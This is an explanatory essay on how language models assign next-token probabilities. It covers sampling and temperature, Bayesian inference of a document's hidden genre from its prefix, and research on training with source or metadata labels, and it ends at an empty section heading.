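# Language models as conditional distributions over text: how a prefix selects the kind of continuation

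## What a language model learns: the probability of the next token given the text so far

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a document, it returns the probability that each token, or unit of text, in its vocabulary comes next. Today's chatbots started out as language models of this kind, neural networks that developers trained to predict a vast collection of documents piece by piece. The collection includes news reports, forum threads, novels, manuals and much else, and a model's output depends heavily on which of these its opening resembles. A single output is therefore weak evidence about the model, because the same network may do much better or much worse after a different opening.

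A token is the unit that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) report an average of four to five characters per token for the models they tested, one of which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. The prefix is all the text the model is conditioned on when it predicts the next token, including a user's question, a company's instructions above that question and the model's own output so far. The continuation is the text the model produces after the prefix. A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained on a large corpus but not trained further.

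### One token at a time

The probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, splits into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences, not only text. A model that predicts only the next token, but does so for every possible prefix, therefore determines the probability of every possible document.

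*Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) describes the result as a table with one row for each prefix and one column for each token. With 50,000 tokens and prefixes of 8,000 tokens, the table has 50,000 to the power 8,000 rows. Any corpus covers only a tiny fraction of them and no network could store them all, so a trained model has to produce sensible rows for prefixes that nobody has ever written. Much of the mathematics below describes the distribution of a corpus exactly, but whether a given network follows it on an unfamiliar prefix is an empirical question.

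At each position in the corpus, the network assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average of these losses over positions, which is called the training loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

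This average is the cross-entropy. Write p for the distribution of the corpus, q for the model's distribution and c for a prefix. Adding and subtracting log p(x | c) inside the average separates it into two terms, with the sums running over all tokens x:

−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = −Σ p(x | c) log p(x | c) + Σ p(x | c) log [ p(x | c) / q(x | c) ]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the corpus is at that point. The second is the KL divergence of the model from the corpus, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, carry out this step for every prefix length and average the results. The entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising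 the KL divergence from the corpus distribution.

A model minimizes its average loss by matching the proportions in which tokens follow a prefix, rather than by putting nearly all its probability on the most common one. Dalal and Misra give the example of "Protein", which might be followed by "synthesis" or "shake". Suppose that in some corpus "synthesis" follows 70% of the time and "shake" 30%. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats, all of it entropy. A model that gives 0.95 to "synthesis" and 0.05 to "shake" has a loss of 0.93. The extra 0.32 is the KL divergence, which comes from the model's overconfidence in "synthesis".

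Log loss is also asymmetric. It is averaged over text that actually occurs, so it penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something in the corpus and only lightly for leaving some probability on text that never occurs. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes log loss as a measure of coverage. Statisticians call the general task density estimation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a program that recites a randomly chosen training document fails at this task, even though it never makes an error if the documents contain none. The corpus includes rare kinds of document, bad writing and wrong answers, and a well-fitted base model gives each a probability that roughly matches its share of the corpus.

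The KL divergence between a real model and the corpus distribution can't be measured directly, because nobody knows the true entropy of text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits a constant to curves of loss against computing power. It takes the constant as an estimate of the entropy and the rest of the loss as an approximation to the KL divergence. Scheibner and colleagues instead compare a model's average uncertainty about the next token with its average loss on real text, which would be equal if the model matched the corpus exactly. With long prefixes of web text, the two agree closely for three of their four models. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the uncertainty is systematically lower than the loss, which means the model is overconfident. They add that a close match to the true distribution is only one possible explanation of the agreement.

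These measurements also use text that people wrote. A low loss guarantees less when a model continues its own output at length. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a bound under which even a small cross-entropy does little, in the worst case, to constrain long generations.

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people could predict English text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and told them the correct letter after each miss. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%. From a longer experiment, in which the subject could see about 100 preceding letters, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits a letter. For comparison, *LLMZip* (2023) obtained an upper bound of 0.709 bits a character with the model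 LLaMA-7B. Shannon also noticed that predictability depended on the kind of text, with newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally harder to predict than ordinary literary English.

### Sampling, temperature and the mode

To generate text, one draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, with each run tracing one path through it. By the chain rule, sampling from the unmodified probabilities produces each whole continuation with the probability that the model assigns to it.

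Most users don't take the probabilities as they stand. They set a temperature τ, which replaces each next-token distribution by

r(x | c) = p(x | c)^(1/τ) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the likeliest token, and above 1 the distribution flattens.

The mode is the single most probable continuation, and it can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row. That sequence has a probability of only about 6.5 in 10²³, and almost every actual run has roughly 60 heads mixed with 40 tails. Similarly, random samples of long text show what the distribution is like, but the mode may resemble none of them.

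A low temperature also doesn't find the mode, the most probable complete continuation, although people often assume it does. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that temperature rescales probabilities separately at each step, using a normaliser Z that depends on the prefix, whereas sharpening the distribution over whole continuations requires one constant for all of them. In a toy case from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model chooses between guessing an answer, with probability 0.6, and planning, with probability 0.4. A temperature of 0.25 raises both probabilities to the fourth power before rescaling, which increases the chance of guessing to about 84%. To extend the example with illustrative numbers, suppose planning always leads to one answer while guessing splits evenly among three. The planned continuation is then the most probable, at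 0.4 against 0.2 for each guess. Raising these four whole-path probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling gives planning about 84%. Temperature favoured guessing instead because, at the first token, it took no account of how the probability would divide later.

### The hidden genre

The corpus is a mixture of kinds of document, and nothing so far has used that fact. Let g be the genre of a document, meaning a hidden type, defined by its source, author, format, subject or quality, that makes some continuations likelier than others. The probability of a next token is the sum of its joint probabilities with each genre, and each joint probability factors in the usual way:

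p(next | prefix) = Σ_g p(next, g | prefix) = Σ_g p(next | prefix, g) · p(g | prefix)

The last factor is the genre weight. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(g | prefix) = p(prefix | g) · p(g) / Σ_h p(prefix | h) · p(h)

where h in the denominator runs over all the genres, so the weight is proportional to p(prefix | g) · p(g). The prior p(g) is the genre's share of the corpus, and p(prefix | g) is the probability that a document of that genre would begin this way. Every genre therefore votes on the next token, with a vote that grows when the genre would have predicted the prefix well.

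In a corpus that is 50% news, 30% forum posts and 20% fiction, a prefix such as "She heard the lock turn and" might, compared with a news report, be twice as likely in a forum post and twenty times as likely in fiction.

| Genre | Prior | Relative likelihood of prefix | Product | Genre weight | Probability of "screamed" | Weight once "screamed" is in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
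| Forum | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Fiction | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.986 |

Fiction had the smallest share of the corpus, but after six words it has a weight of 0.78. The probability of "screamed" is 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.002 + 0.78 × 0.03, or about 0.024, nearly all of it from fiction. If the draw produces "screamed", that word joins the prefix and counts as evidence like any other word, raising fiction's weight to about 0.99. The next word then comes almost entirely from the fiction distribution and tends to add more evidence for fiction, so the continuation settles into one genre.

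A prefix that gives fiction a weight of 0.78, forum posts 0.12 and news 0.10 can still lead to a news report. Suppose that "told" (as in "told police") has probability 0.02 in news, 0.005 in forum posts and 0.001 in fiction. It will be the next token in about one run in 300, and in that run news will then have the highest weight, 0.59. Averaged over all possible next tokens, the weights don't change, so fiction's expected weight after the draw is still 0.78. At temperature 1, if the genres are distinct enough to tell apart eventually, about 78 runs in 100 from this prefix therefore end up as fiction, 12 as forum posts and 10 as news. Someone who looked only at the most probable continuation, or sampled at a temperature near zero, might see the same passage of fiction every time and never learn that the model could have produced a news report.

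How fast does the settling go? The chain rule applies inside each genre too, so the likelihood of a prefix is a product over its tokens and the log odds between two genres are a sum:

log odds after the prefix = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, g) / p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, h) ]

If genre g predicts each token better than genre h by an average of 0.3 nats, a factor of only 1.35 per token, then 20 tokens give g an advantage of 6 nats, a factor of e⁶, or about 400. In this corpus, the prior probability is 0.2 for fiction and 0.5 for news, so a sentence or two with that advantage for fiction raises its odds over news to about 160 to 1.

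A difference of 0.3 nats a token looks modest by the rough yardstick of *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a model with specialised sub-networks for each of eight kinds of text, then switched off those for one kind and measured how much worse the model predicted text of that kind. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 8.9 to 20.9 on US court opinions, or 0.85 nats a token, and from 20.9 to 27.3 on general web text, or 0.27 nats. The model was small, and the comparison is with a blend of the other sub-networks rather than with a single other genre.

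In practice the evidence probably accumulates more slowly than the plain sum suggests. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) also write the log odds of a hidden concept as the log prior odds plus a log likelihood ratio. They fit this formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples in the prefix. The fitted formula has a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data, but it includes a term that makes each further example count for less than the one before. The result doesn't carry over exactly to single tokens in a base model, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had gone through further training and the study measured evidence in whole examples. It is still a reason to treat the factor of 400 as what ideal updating would give.

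The mixture formula is an identity, so it holds for the corpus however one draws the genres. Whether networks do anything like it is a separate question, and some of the best early evidence comes from people who built it in by hand. Gururangan and colleagues computed genre weights by Bayes' rule and used them to blend their specialists. After about 100,000 tokens of Reddit comments, the weights were roughly 80% Reddit, 11% general web text and 8% news. More surprisingly, the blend predicted Reddit comments better (perplexity 28.1) than the Reddit specialists did on their own when the experimenters gave the model the correct label (30.6). A single label was too coarse, because some Reddit passages read like news or web pages, and the weights can reflect that.

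Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained separate language models for separate kinds of text and combined them using only the two formulas above. The ensemble beat a single ordinary model trained with the same computation. Ensembles whose members were trained on random slices of the data did worse, so the gain came from dividing the data by kind of text and not just from having more parameters. The weights were also sparse, with most of the total on a few members, as one would expect from adding log odds.

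An ordinary model has no such machinery. It is a single network trained on all the text. In the experiments of Gururangan and colleagues, its disadvantage shrank as the models grew. At the smallest scale, the ordinary model had an average perplexity of 20.6 on the training genres, against 17.8 for the blended model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 13.8 and 13.4. (The blended model had more parameters in total, but the two took the same amount of computation to train.) A likely explanation is that a large enough network picks up the genre from the prefix without a label, but this is an inference from loss figures, and other explanations would fit them too.

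Scheibner and colleagues consider one such rival. They found that the loss per character on web text keeps falling as the prefix grows, out to about 10,000 characters. A hidden variable common to the whole document would explain this, since a longer prefix identifies the variable more precisely. So would direct dependence between words thousands of characters apart, such as a name that returns at the end of an article. They don't choose between these explanations, but they note that the loss shows no sign of levelling off, so text with the hidden variable held fixed would have to be very predictable. Broad genres like "news" cannot fully explain the result, though a variable as specific as "this reporter's article on this trial" might come closer. A cleaner test needs a corpus built from genres the experimenter chose. For that case, there is also a proof that the weights concentrate on the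 true genre under stated conditions.

This account relies heavily on genre, which is a vague notion. Gururangan and colleagues say that the field has no rigorous definition of a domain, their word for genre. They sorted documents by source, while *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) used a clustering algorithm to sort them and applied the same mixture formula. The choice of prior is also unsettled. *HDEE* (2025) got its best results by giving every genre the same prior, whereas Gururangan and colleagues did better with priors estimated from the text at hand. The vagueness is tolerable as long as one remembers that the formula is exact for any sorting but useful only for some. It would hold even for a sorting that explains nothing, such as one based on whether a document has an even or odd number of words.

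Any commitment a language model has to a genre lies in the text so far, not in a choice made at the start. Shanahan and colleagues describe a similar case in the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object consistent with all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that is equally consistent. It had never settled on one object. The text so far had ruled some objects out, and the rest kept their probabilities until one was sampled in the final reply.

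### Three senses of "can do"

"The model can prove this theorem" may mean that a proof is likely after the given prefix, that a proof is likely after at least one prefix, or that a proof appears among many samples and someone can identify it. The mixture formula shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose a base model is given a student's question written as a hasty forum post. The genre weights are 0.98 for forum threads, where the reply is a correct proof 1% of the time, and 0.02 for textbooks, where it is correct half the time. The probability of a correct proof is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 2%, and anyone testing the model this way will conclude that it can't do the problem. If the same question is written as a numbered exercise under a chapter heading, nearly all the weight goes to textbooks, and the probability rises to about 50% with no change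 to the network's parameters. This is steering, and dialogue prompts rely on it. Another option is to keep the forum post and draw 100 samples. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, but a proof checker or a patient reader has to find it, because each sample still has only a 2% chance of being correct.

Shanahan and colleagues write that the capacity of the underlying model is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. Here, "can produce" means that the output is likely after some prefix. The claim is fair, but the prefix has to be one that somebody could write without already having the answer. If a prefix contains a proof and asks for a copy, the proof becomes very likely, but this is not evidence of mathematical ability.

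Sampling also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because models of this kind give every token a probability above zero and so could eventually produce any text. Even a program that chose tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. Success is therefore evidence about a model only if it comes within a limited number of samples, such as 100.

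There is also a limit to what changing the genre can achieve, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities within each genre and can't exceed the highest of them. If textbooks in the student's case yield a correct proof half the time, shifting weight from forum threads to textbooks can't raise the overall probability above half. Doing better requires selecting among samples, changing the model's parameters, or using a prefix that helps within the genre, such as one with a useful lemma already worked out.

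## Models trained with each document's source written at the top

An ordinary language model has to infer a document's genre from the prefix. Developers can instead write the genre at the top of every training document, and then anyone can change the label, keep the rest of the prefix and see what happens. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did this at Salesforce with a model of 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of text. The text came from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews, news sites, 45 Reddit forums and several other collections, and every training sequence began with a code for its source. If c now stands for that code, the model learns

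p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

This is the chain rule with the code added to every prefix. In the mixture formula, the model learns the prediction within each genre, and the user picks the genre instead of having the model weight the possible genres. The code affects the prediction from the first token, when there is no other text to infer a genre from.

Under the code Horror, the model continues "A knife" with "handle pulled through the open hole in the front", followed by a scream and a weeping spider. Under Reviews, it continues the same two words with "is a tool and this one does the job well", then gives a rating of 4.0 and mentions a husband who cuts up his own meat. "My neighbor is" leads to a complaint about a jerk under Relationships and to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal.

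The training text for one large collection of web pages included each page's address. Keskar and colleagues then prompted the model with made-up addresses. A CNN address dated 20 September 2007 and ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" produced a report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair. With the year changed to 2014, the leaders were Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 they were Donald Trump and Theresa May. The date selects the right period, but it doesn't make the story accurate. Blair had left office in June 2007, and the 2018 headline describes a first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017.

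These are chosen examples with one continuation each, so they don't show how often a code works. In one of them, the code for a politics forum and a French opening led to a French forum post about American politics, although the training data contained no such posts. The corpus distribution is undefined for this combination of code and opening, but the network still produced something sensible.

### Inferring the source from the text

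A model of p(x | c) can also run in the other direction. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

To find the most likely source of a sentence, we run the model on the sentence once with each code, add up the log probabilities of the tokens, add the log of the code's prior probability, and pick the code with the highest total. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution. It explicitly calculates the genre weight from the previous section.

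The natural prior is each source's share of the training data. Keskar and colleagues found that it favoured large sources too heavily, so they gave every source the same prior. Under the natural prior, a source with 1,000 times as much text as another starts with an advantage of 6.9 nats in log odds. If the smaller source predicts each token better by 0.3 nats, it needs 23 tokens to offset that advantage, but the published test sentences have at most 13 words. With corpus shares as the prior, p(c | x) estimates where a sentence found in the corpus probably came from, and an ideal base model would use these weights to continue it. With a uniform prior, p(c | x) no longer estimates this, and the ranking depends only on how probable the sentence is under each source.

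The rankings were sensitive to punctuation. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top three sources were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science, in that order. Without the full stop, the top three were the forums for simple explanations, science and unpopular opinions.

A full stop is also a token, so it multiplies each source's likelihood by the probability that the source would end the sentence there. Suppose that the explanation forum is 0.5 nats ahead of the opinion forum after five words, and that a full stop is three times as likely in the opinion forum. The full stop adds 1.1 nats for the opinion forum, putting it 0.6 ahead. After so few words, a single token can change which genre has more weight. The weights also don't indicate whether a claim is true, as Keskar and colleagues stress, and contradictory claims are often attributed to the same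 sources because people argue about them in the same places.

### Labels for most of training and none at the end

CTRL needs a code every time it runs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) wanted the benefits of labels in a model that also works without them. Their method, MeCo, puts the web domain (such as en.wikipedia.org) above each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain above it.

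The unlabelled phase is essential. A model that had addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmark tasks when tested without them, while an ordinary model averaged 55.7. The first model had only learned to predict text when given its source.

The main comparison is between models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens. With five solved examples in each prompt and no web address, the MeCo model averaged 56.7, one point above the ordinary model. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match that. The MeCo model showed no improvement in perplexity on held-out text, scoring 13.3 against the ordinary model's 13.2.

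Pre-training is expensive, and Gao and colleagues ran each setting once, so it is hard to tell how much of the one-point gain is noise. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the ordinary model's training on three different portions of data and got averages of 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. But the three runs shared their first 90%, so this estimate leaves out most of the ways two training runs can differ. The benchmarks also add noise. With 1,000 questions per task, each ten-task average has a standard error of about half a point, although the error of the difference is smaller if both models answer the same questions. The gain's consistency is better evidence that it is real. The MeCo model came out ahead at all four sizes, by between 0.2 and 1.0 points, and on two other corpora, by 0.8 and 1.1.

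Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the same model by putting an address back into the prompt. They tried two real addresses on four multiple-choice tasks, this time with no solved examples. One was boards.4chan.org, a message board notorious for offensive posts, and the other was factmonster.com, a trivia site.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
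|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same model answering the same questions scored 60.9 with the trivia site's address, 53.6 with the message board's and 54.7 with no address. Testing it only without an address would have missed the six-point gain. The drop from 54.7 to 53.6 is too small to mean much alone, since the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.6 points, but the message board's address lowered all four scores and the trivia site's raised all four. The mixture account predicts this pattern if trivia sites tend to follow a question with its correct answer and message boards often don't.

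A web address in the prompt helps a model much less if its training documents had no addresses above them. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of the ten tasks, such as factquizmaster.com, without testing alternatives. With five solved examples in the prompt, the addresses raised the MeCo model's score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8.

The outcome was different in the toxicity test, where the address en.wikipedia.org lowered the average toxicity score of both models, though it lowered MeCo's further. The researchers sampled 4,096 short texts from each model, first from an empty prefix and then after the address, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. The base model's response may be partly because the name Wikipedia is common in ordinary web text, so any model trained on the web can associate it with a kind of writing, whereas nobody had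 used the name factquizmaster.com. The starting points also differ. An empty prefix leaves the genre weights at their corpus shares, so the address is the only evidence of genre, while five solved quiz questions already largely establish the genre and leave an address less to add. Training with labels therefore strengthens steering by source, but a base model can respond to a familiar source name without such training.

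### Where the training gain comes from

It would be natural to credit the one-point gain to the information in the label. For an ideal predictor, however, that information is worth very little. The probability of a document is a sum over sources, so it is at least as large as any single term in that sum:

p(x) ≥ p(c) · p(x | c), and therefore log p(x | c) − log p(x) ≤ −log p(c)

The left side of the second inequality is how much knowing the source reduces the total loss on a document. English Wikipedia supplies 0.256% of the documents in the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, so for an ideal model its label can reduce the loss by at most 6.0 nats per document. For an article of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, compared with a total loss of about 2.6 nats per token. Most of the reduction comes in the first sentences, because the source soon becomes clear from the text. A label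 can therefore matter a good deal for a short question even though it barely changes average loss. If labels help a model that is tested without them, they must do so by changing what the network learns.

In one ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with its own random string, so pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average was again 56.7, so marking which documents belong together was apparently enough to produce the benefit. Labels that kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2, and topics written by another language model gave 56.6. The researchers suggest that the network might learn to draw more on useful sources or might build more orderly internal representations of the corpus, but they don't decide between these explanations. Random strings would presumably be useless for steering with invented names, because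 a new string has no connection with any known site. The training benefit and the ability to steer are therefore at least partly separate.

Results for other labels are less consistent. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and averaged each model's scores on nine tasks.

| What accompanied each document | Nine-task average |
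|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Free description at the end of the document | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1 |

The score is an automatic rating of how educational a page is. It did not help as a label when rounded to a whole number, but a finer version improved performance by 0.6 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that a label placed at the top of a document has to be fine-grained to speed up training.

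The last two rows are hard to explain if labels work by identifying the genre. The model reads from left to right, so a label at the end cannot help it predict any of the document's tokens. Learning to predict the label may train the network to keep track of the topic, but that is a different benefit. Five tokens that are identical for every document carry no information about any of them, yet the average still rose by 0.4. Fan and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds only for settings that had beaten the baseline, so differences of a few tenths deserve caution. Even so, part of the gain from a label may be unrelated to genre.

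Full addresses add another complication because the last part often repeats words from the page's title, which the model can copy to lower its training loss. The whole address averaged 47.7, compared with 47.2 for the domain alone and 46.9 for the part after the domain, so each part seems to contribute something the other doesn't.

### The cost when the prefix is short

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a drawback to labels using a corpus they built so that they knew the genre of every sequence. They generated strings of symbols from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing a symbol with two or three others. Each string starts as one symbol and goes through five rounds of replacement. Each round has two alternative sets of rules, and every string uses one of the two, drawn at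 random. These five binary choices give 32 grammars, and each string's label lists its choices.

The team trained small transformers, the usual type of network for language models, on these strings. Half of the training strings began with a label and half with blank tokens in its place. Depending on the version of the corpus, the label gave the first choice, the first three or all five. A control version had blanks in place of every label. Tests used blanks unless stated otherwise.

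To test whether a network's internal activations encoded the grammar, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the five choices from them. Training with labels made the classifiers less accurate on short prefixes. After five tokens, they performed at about chance for networks trained with three or five choices in the label, and better for the control. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

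In the second test, each model received the beginning of a grammatical string and had to complete it. The score was the share of completed strings that were grammatical.

| Choices in the training label | Prefix of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
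| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With longer prefixes, a label that gave one or three of the choices raised the score by two to seven points. The full label was never clearly better than no label, and models trained with it completed no strings correctly when given a five-token prefix.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the mixture formula, using the list of choices in place of the genre. To continue a string without a label, a model needs both the prediction within each grammar and the weight of each grammar. When a training string comes with its label, the model doesn't need the weights, so it is trained only on the predictions. Labels therefore make it easier to learn what each grammar does, but give the model less training in inferring which grammar is in use. Suppose a prefix gives one of two grammars a weight of 0.9, and a certain token has probability 0.8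 in that grammar and 0.1 in the other. The correct prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has learned both grammars perfectly but always weights them equally predicts 0.45. Once a longer prefix makes the grammar obvious, a model trained with labels no longer has this disadvantage and still benefits from having learned each grammar better.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. On test strings without labels, every version of the model had nearly the same loss, even early on (0.8866 or 0.8867 at the fifth position), where poorer inference of the grammar should have raised it. The 0% is particularly odd. Real strings are all grammatical, so if a model gives grammatical completions less than 1% of its probability, its loss over the rest of a real string must exceed the entropy by at least 4.6 nats. The longest possible string has 243 tokens, so the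 excess averages at least 0.019 nats per token, but the models' losses differed by no more than 0.0005 at any measured position.

The completion test may explain part of the mismatch. As Higuchi and colleagues define it, the prefixes come from the pooled rules of all the grammars, whereas each training string followed only one. They also say only that the models generated text token by token. If the models always took the likeliest token, a tiny change in two nearly equal probabilities could spoil every completion. Either way, the fall from 81% to 0% probably overstates how much the models' distributions differed. The linear classifier result doesn't depend on generation, so it is firmer evidence that labels impaired inference from short prefixes.

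The same pattern appears, more weakly, in real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, with labels on a random 90% of the text throughout training. When tested without a label, the model trained with full URLs averaged 47.8 on nine tasks with five solved examples in the prompt, and 46.9 with none. An ordinary model averaged 46.7 in both cases. Training with a coarse quality score as the label did almost no harm when the prompt had solved examples (46.6), but lowered the average to 45.8 when it had none. Solved examples demonstrate the task as well as lengthen the prefix, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prefix length, but the direction agrees with the grammar study.

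The same experiments did not reproduce MeCo's gain. With MeCo's schedule of 90% labelled text followed by 10% unlabelled text, the average was 46.7 with solved examples and 46.2 without. The researchers say differences in data, models and evaluation software may explain this. Their own result with addresses mixed in throughout held up better, at 47.7 in later experiments with three seeds. It is therefore reasonable to think that addresses help somewhat in training, but the best way to use them is unsettled.

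### Turning a label up

Labels can be useful for steering a model even if training with them doesn't improve its results on unlabeled prompts. In experiments by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, training with coarse topic and format labels left the average score at 46.7 when the test prompts had no labels, but adding a matching label to the prompts raised it to 47.5. For the model trained with addresses, adding a matching address raised the average from 47.8 to 48.3.

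The three researchers also exaggerated the effect of the label. They replaced each next-token distribution by one proportional to

p(x | prefix) · [ p(x | prefix, c) / p(x | prefix) ]^γ

With γ = 0 the label has no effect, and with γ = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction under the label. They mostly used γ = 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(c | prefix, x) / p(c | prefix), the factor by which the token x would raise the weight of genre c. Setting γ above 1 therefore makes the tokens most distinctive of a genre more frequent than they actually are in it. With a horror label, for example, the output would presumably mention screams more often than horror stories do. The output no longer follows any distribution found in the corpus, which is a reason to use the method for controlling text and not for sampling what a genre is like.

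### Labels in newer models

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether labels help a model choose between answers that are correct in different places. For example, the agency that releases census numbers differs from country to country. They trained pairs of models on the same 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, one with the web address, country and continent above each article and one without. At test time, both models were given the name of a country and its continent. The test set had 1,700 questions, each asked about two countries, and a model succeeded on a question if its scores shifted towards the locally correct answer for both.

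At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with labels succeeded on 7.78% of pairs and the ordinary one on 6.04%. At 3 billion, the figures were 24.13% and 21.36%. Each model comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Tripling the number of parameters helped far more than adding labels, and the larger ordinary model reached 21.36% without ever training with a country label. Country names appear in all kinds of articles, so the model could connect them with local facts anyway, which it could hardly do with an invented quiz site.

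Labels also could not replace missing text, because a label can only direct a model towards kinds of text it was trained on. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of the training data, predictions for news from that continent got worse whether or not the articles had labels.

Labels have also reached large production models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes a readable line above each training document with its content type, language, domain and source. Training at first counted the loss on this line too. For a label M and a document x, that loss is

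−log p(M, x) = −log p(M) − log p(x | M)

The model learns from the first term how common each kind of document is, and from the second what such documents contain. Later in training, the developers dropped the first term. They hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so further training could focus entirely on the text.

All these labels share the weakness of sitting in the same stream of text as everything else. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write out the mixture formula for a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit and observe that whoever writes the prefix controls the genre weight. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can pull an ordinary model towards Reddit. In principle, a label that was correct on every training document prevents this, because no later text should count against it. In practice, the network has had little or no training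 on documents that contradict their own labels, so nothing guarantees that it will follow the label when the text conflicts with it.

They instead keep labels out of the text. A separate network processes the labels, and the language model can read its output but can't write to it. The labels are also much more detailed than a source name. For their larger model, the researchers chose 844 features of meaning, each with a short description, and marked some of them as present or absent in each upcoming segment of a few hundred tokens. They also spliced together segments from different documents, so that the preceding text would be a poor guide to what came next and the model would have to rely on the labels. This extends older work that marked stretches of training text only as good or bad. Castillo and colleagues report that those marks could reduce undesirable output without hurting performance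 on other tasks, and researchers have proposed similar marks for code.

The separation is complete only while someone supplies the labels. Otherwise, the model must predict the next segment's features from the text so far and then condition on that prediction, so the genre weight depends on the prefix again.

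## A synthetic corpus with five hidden document types

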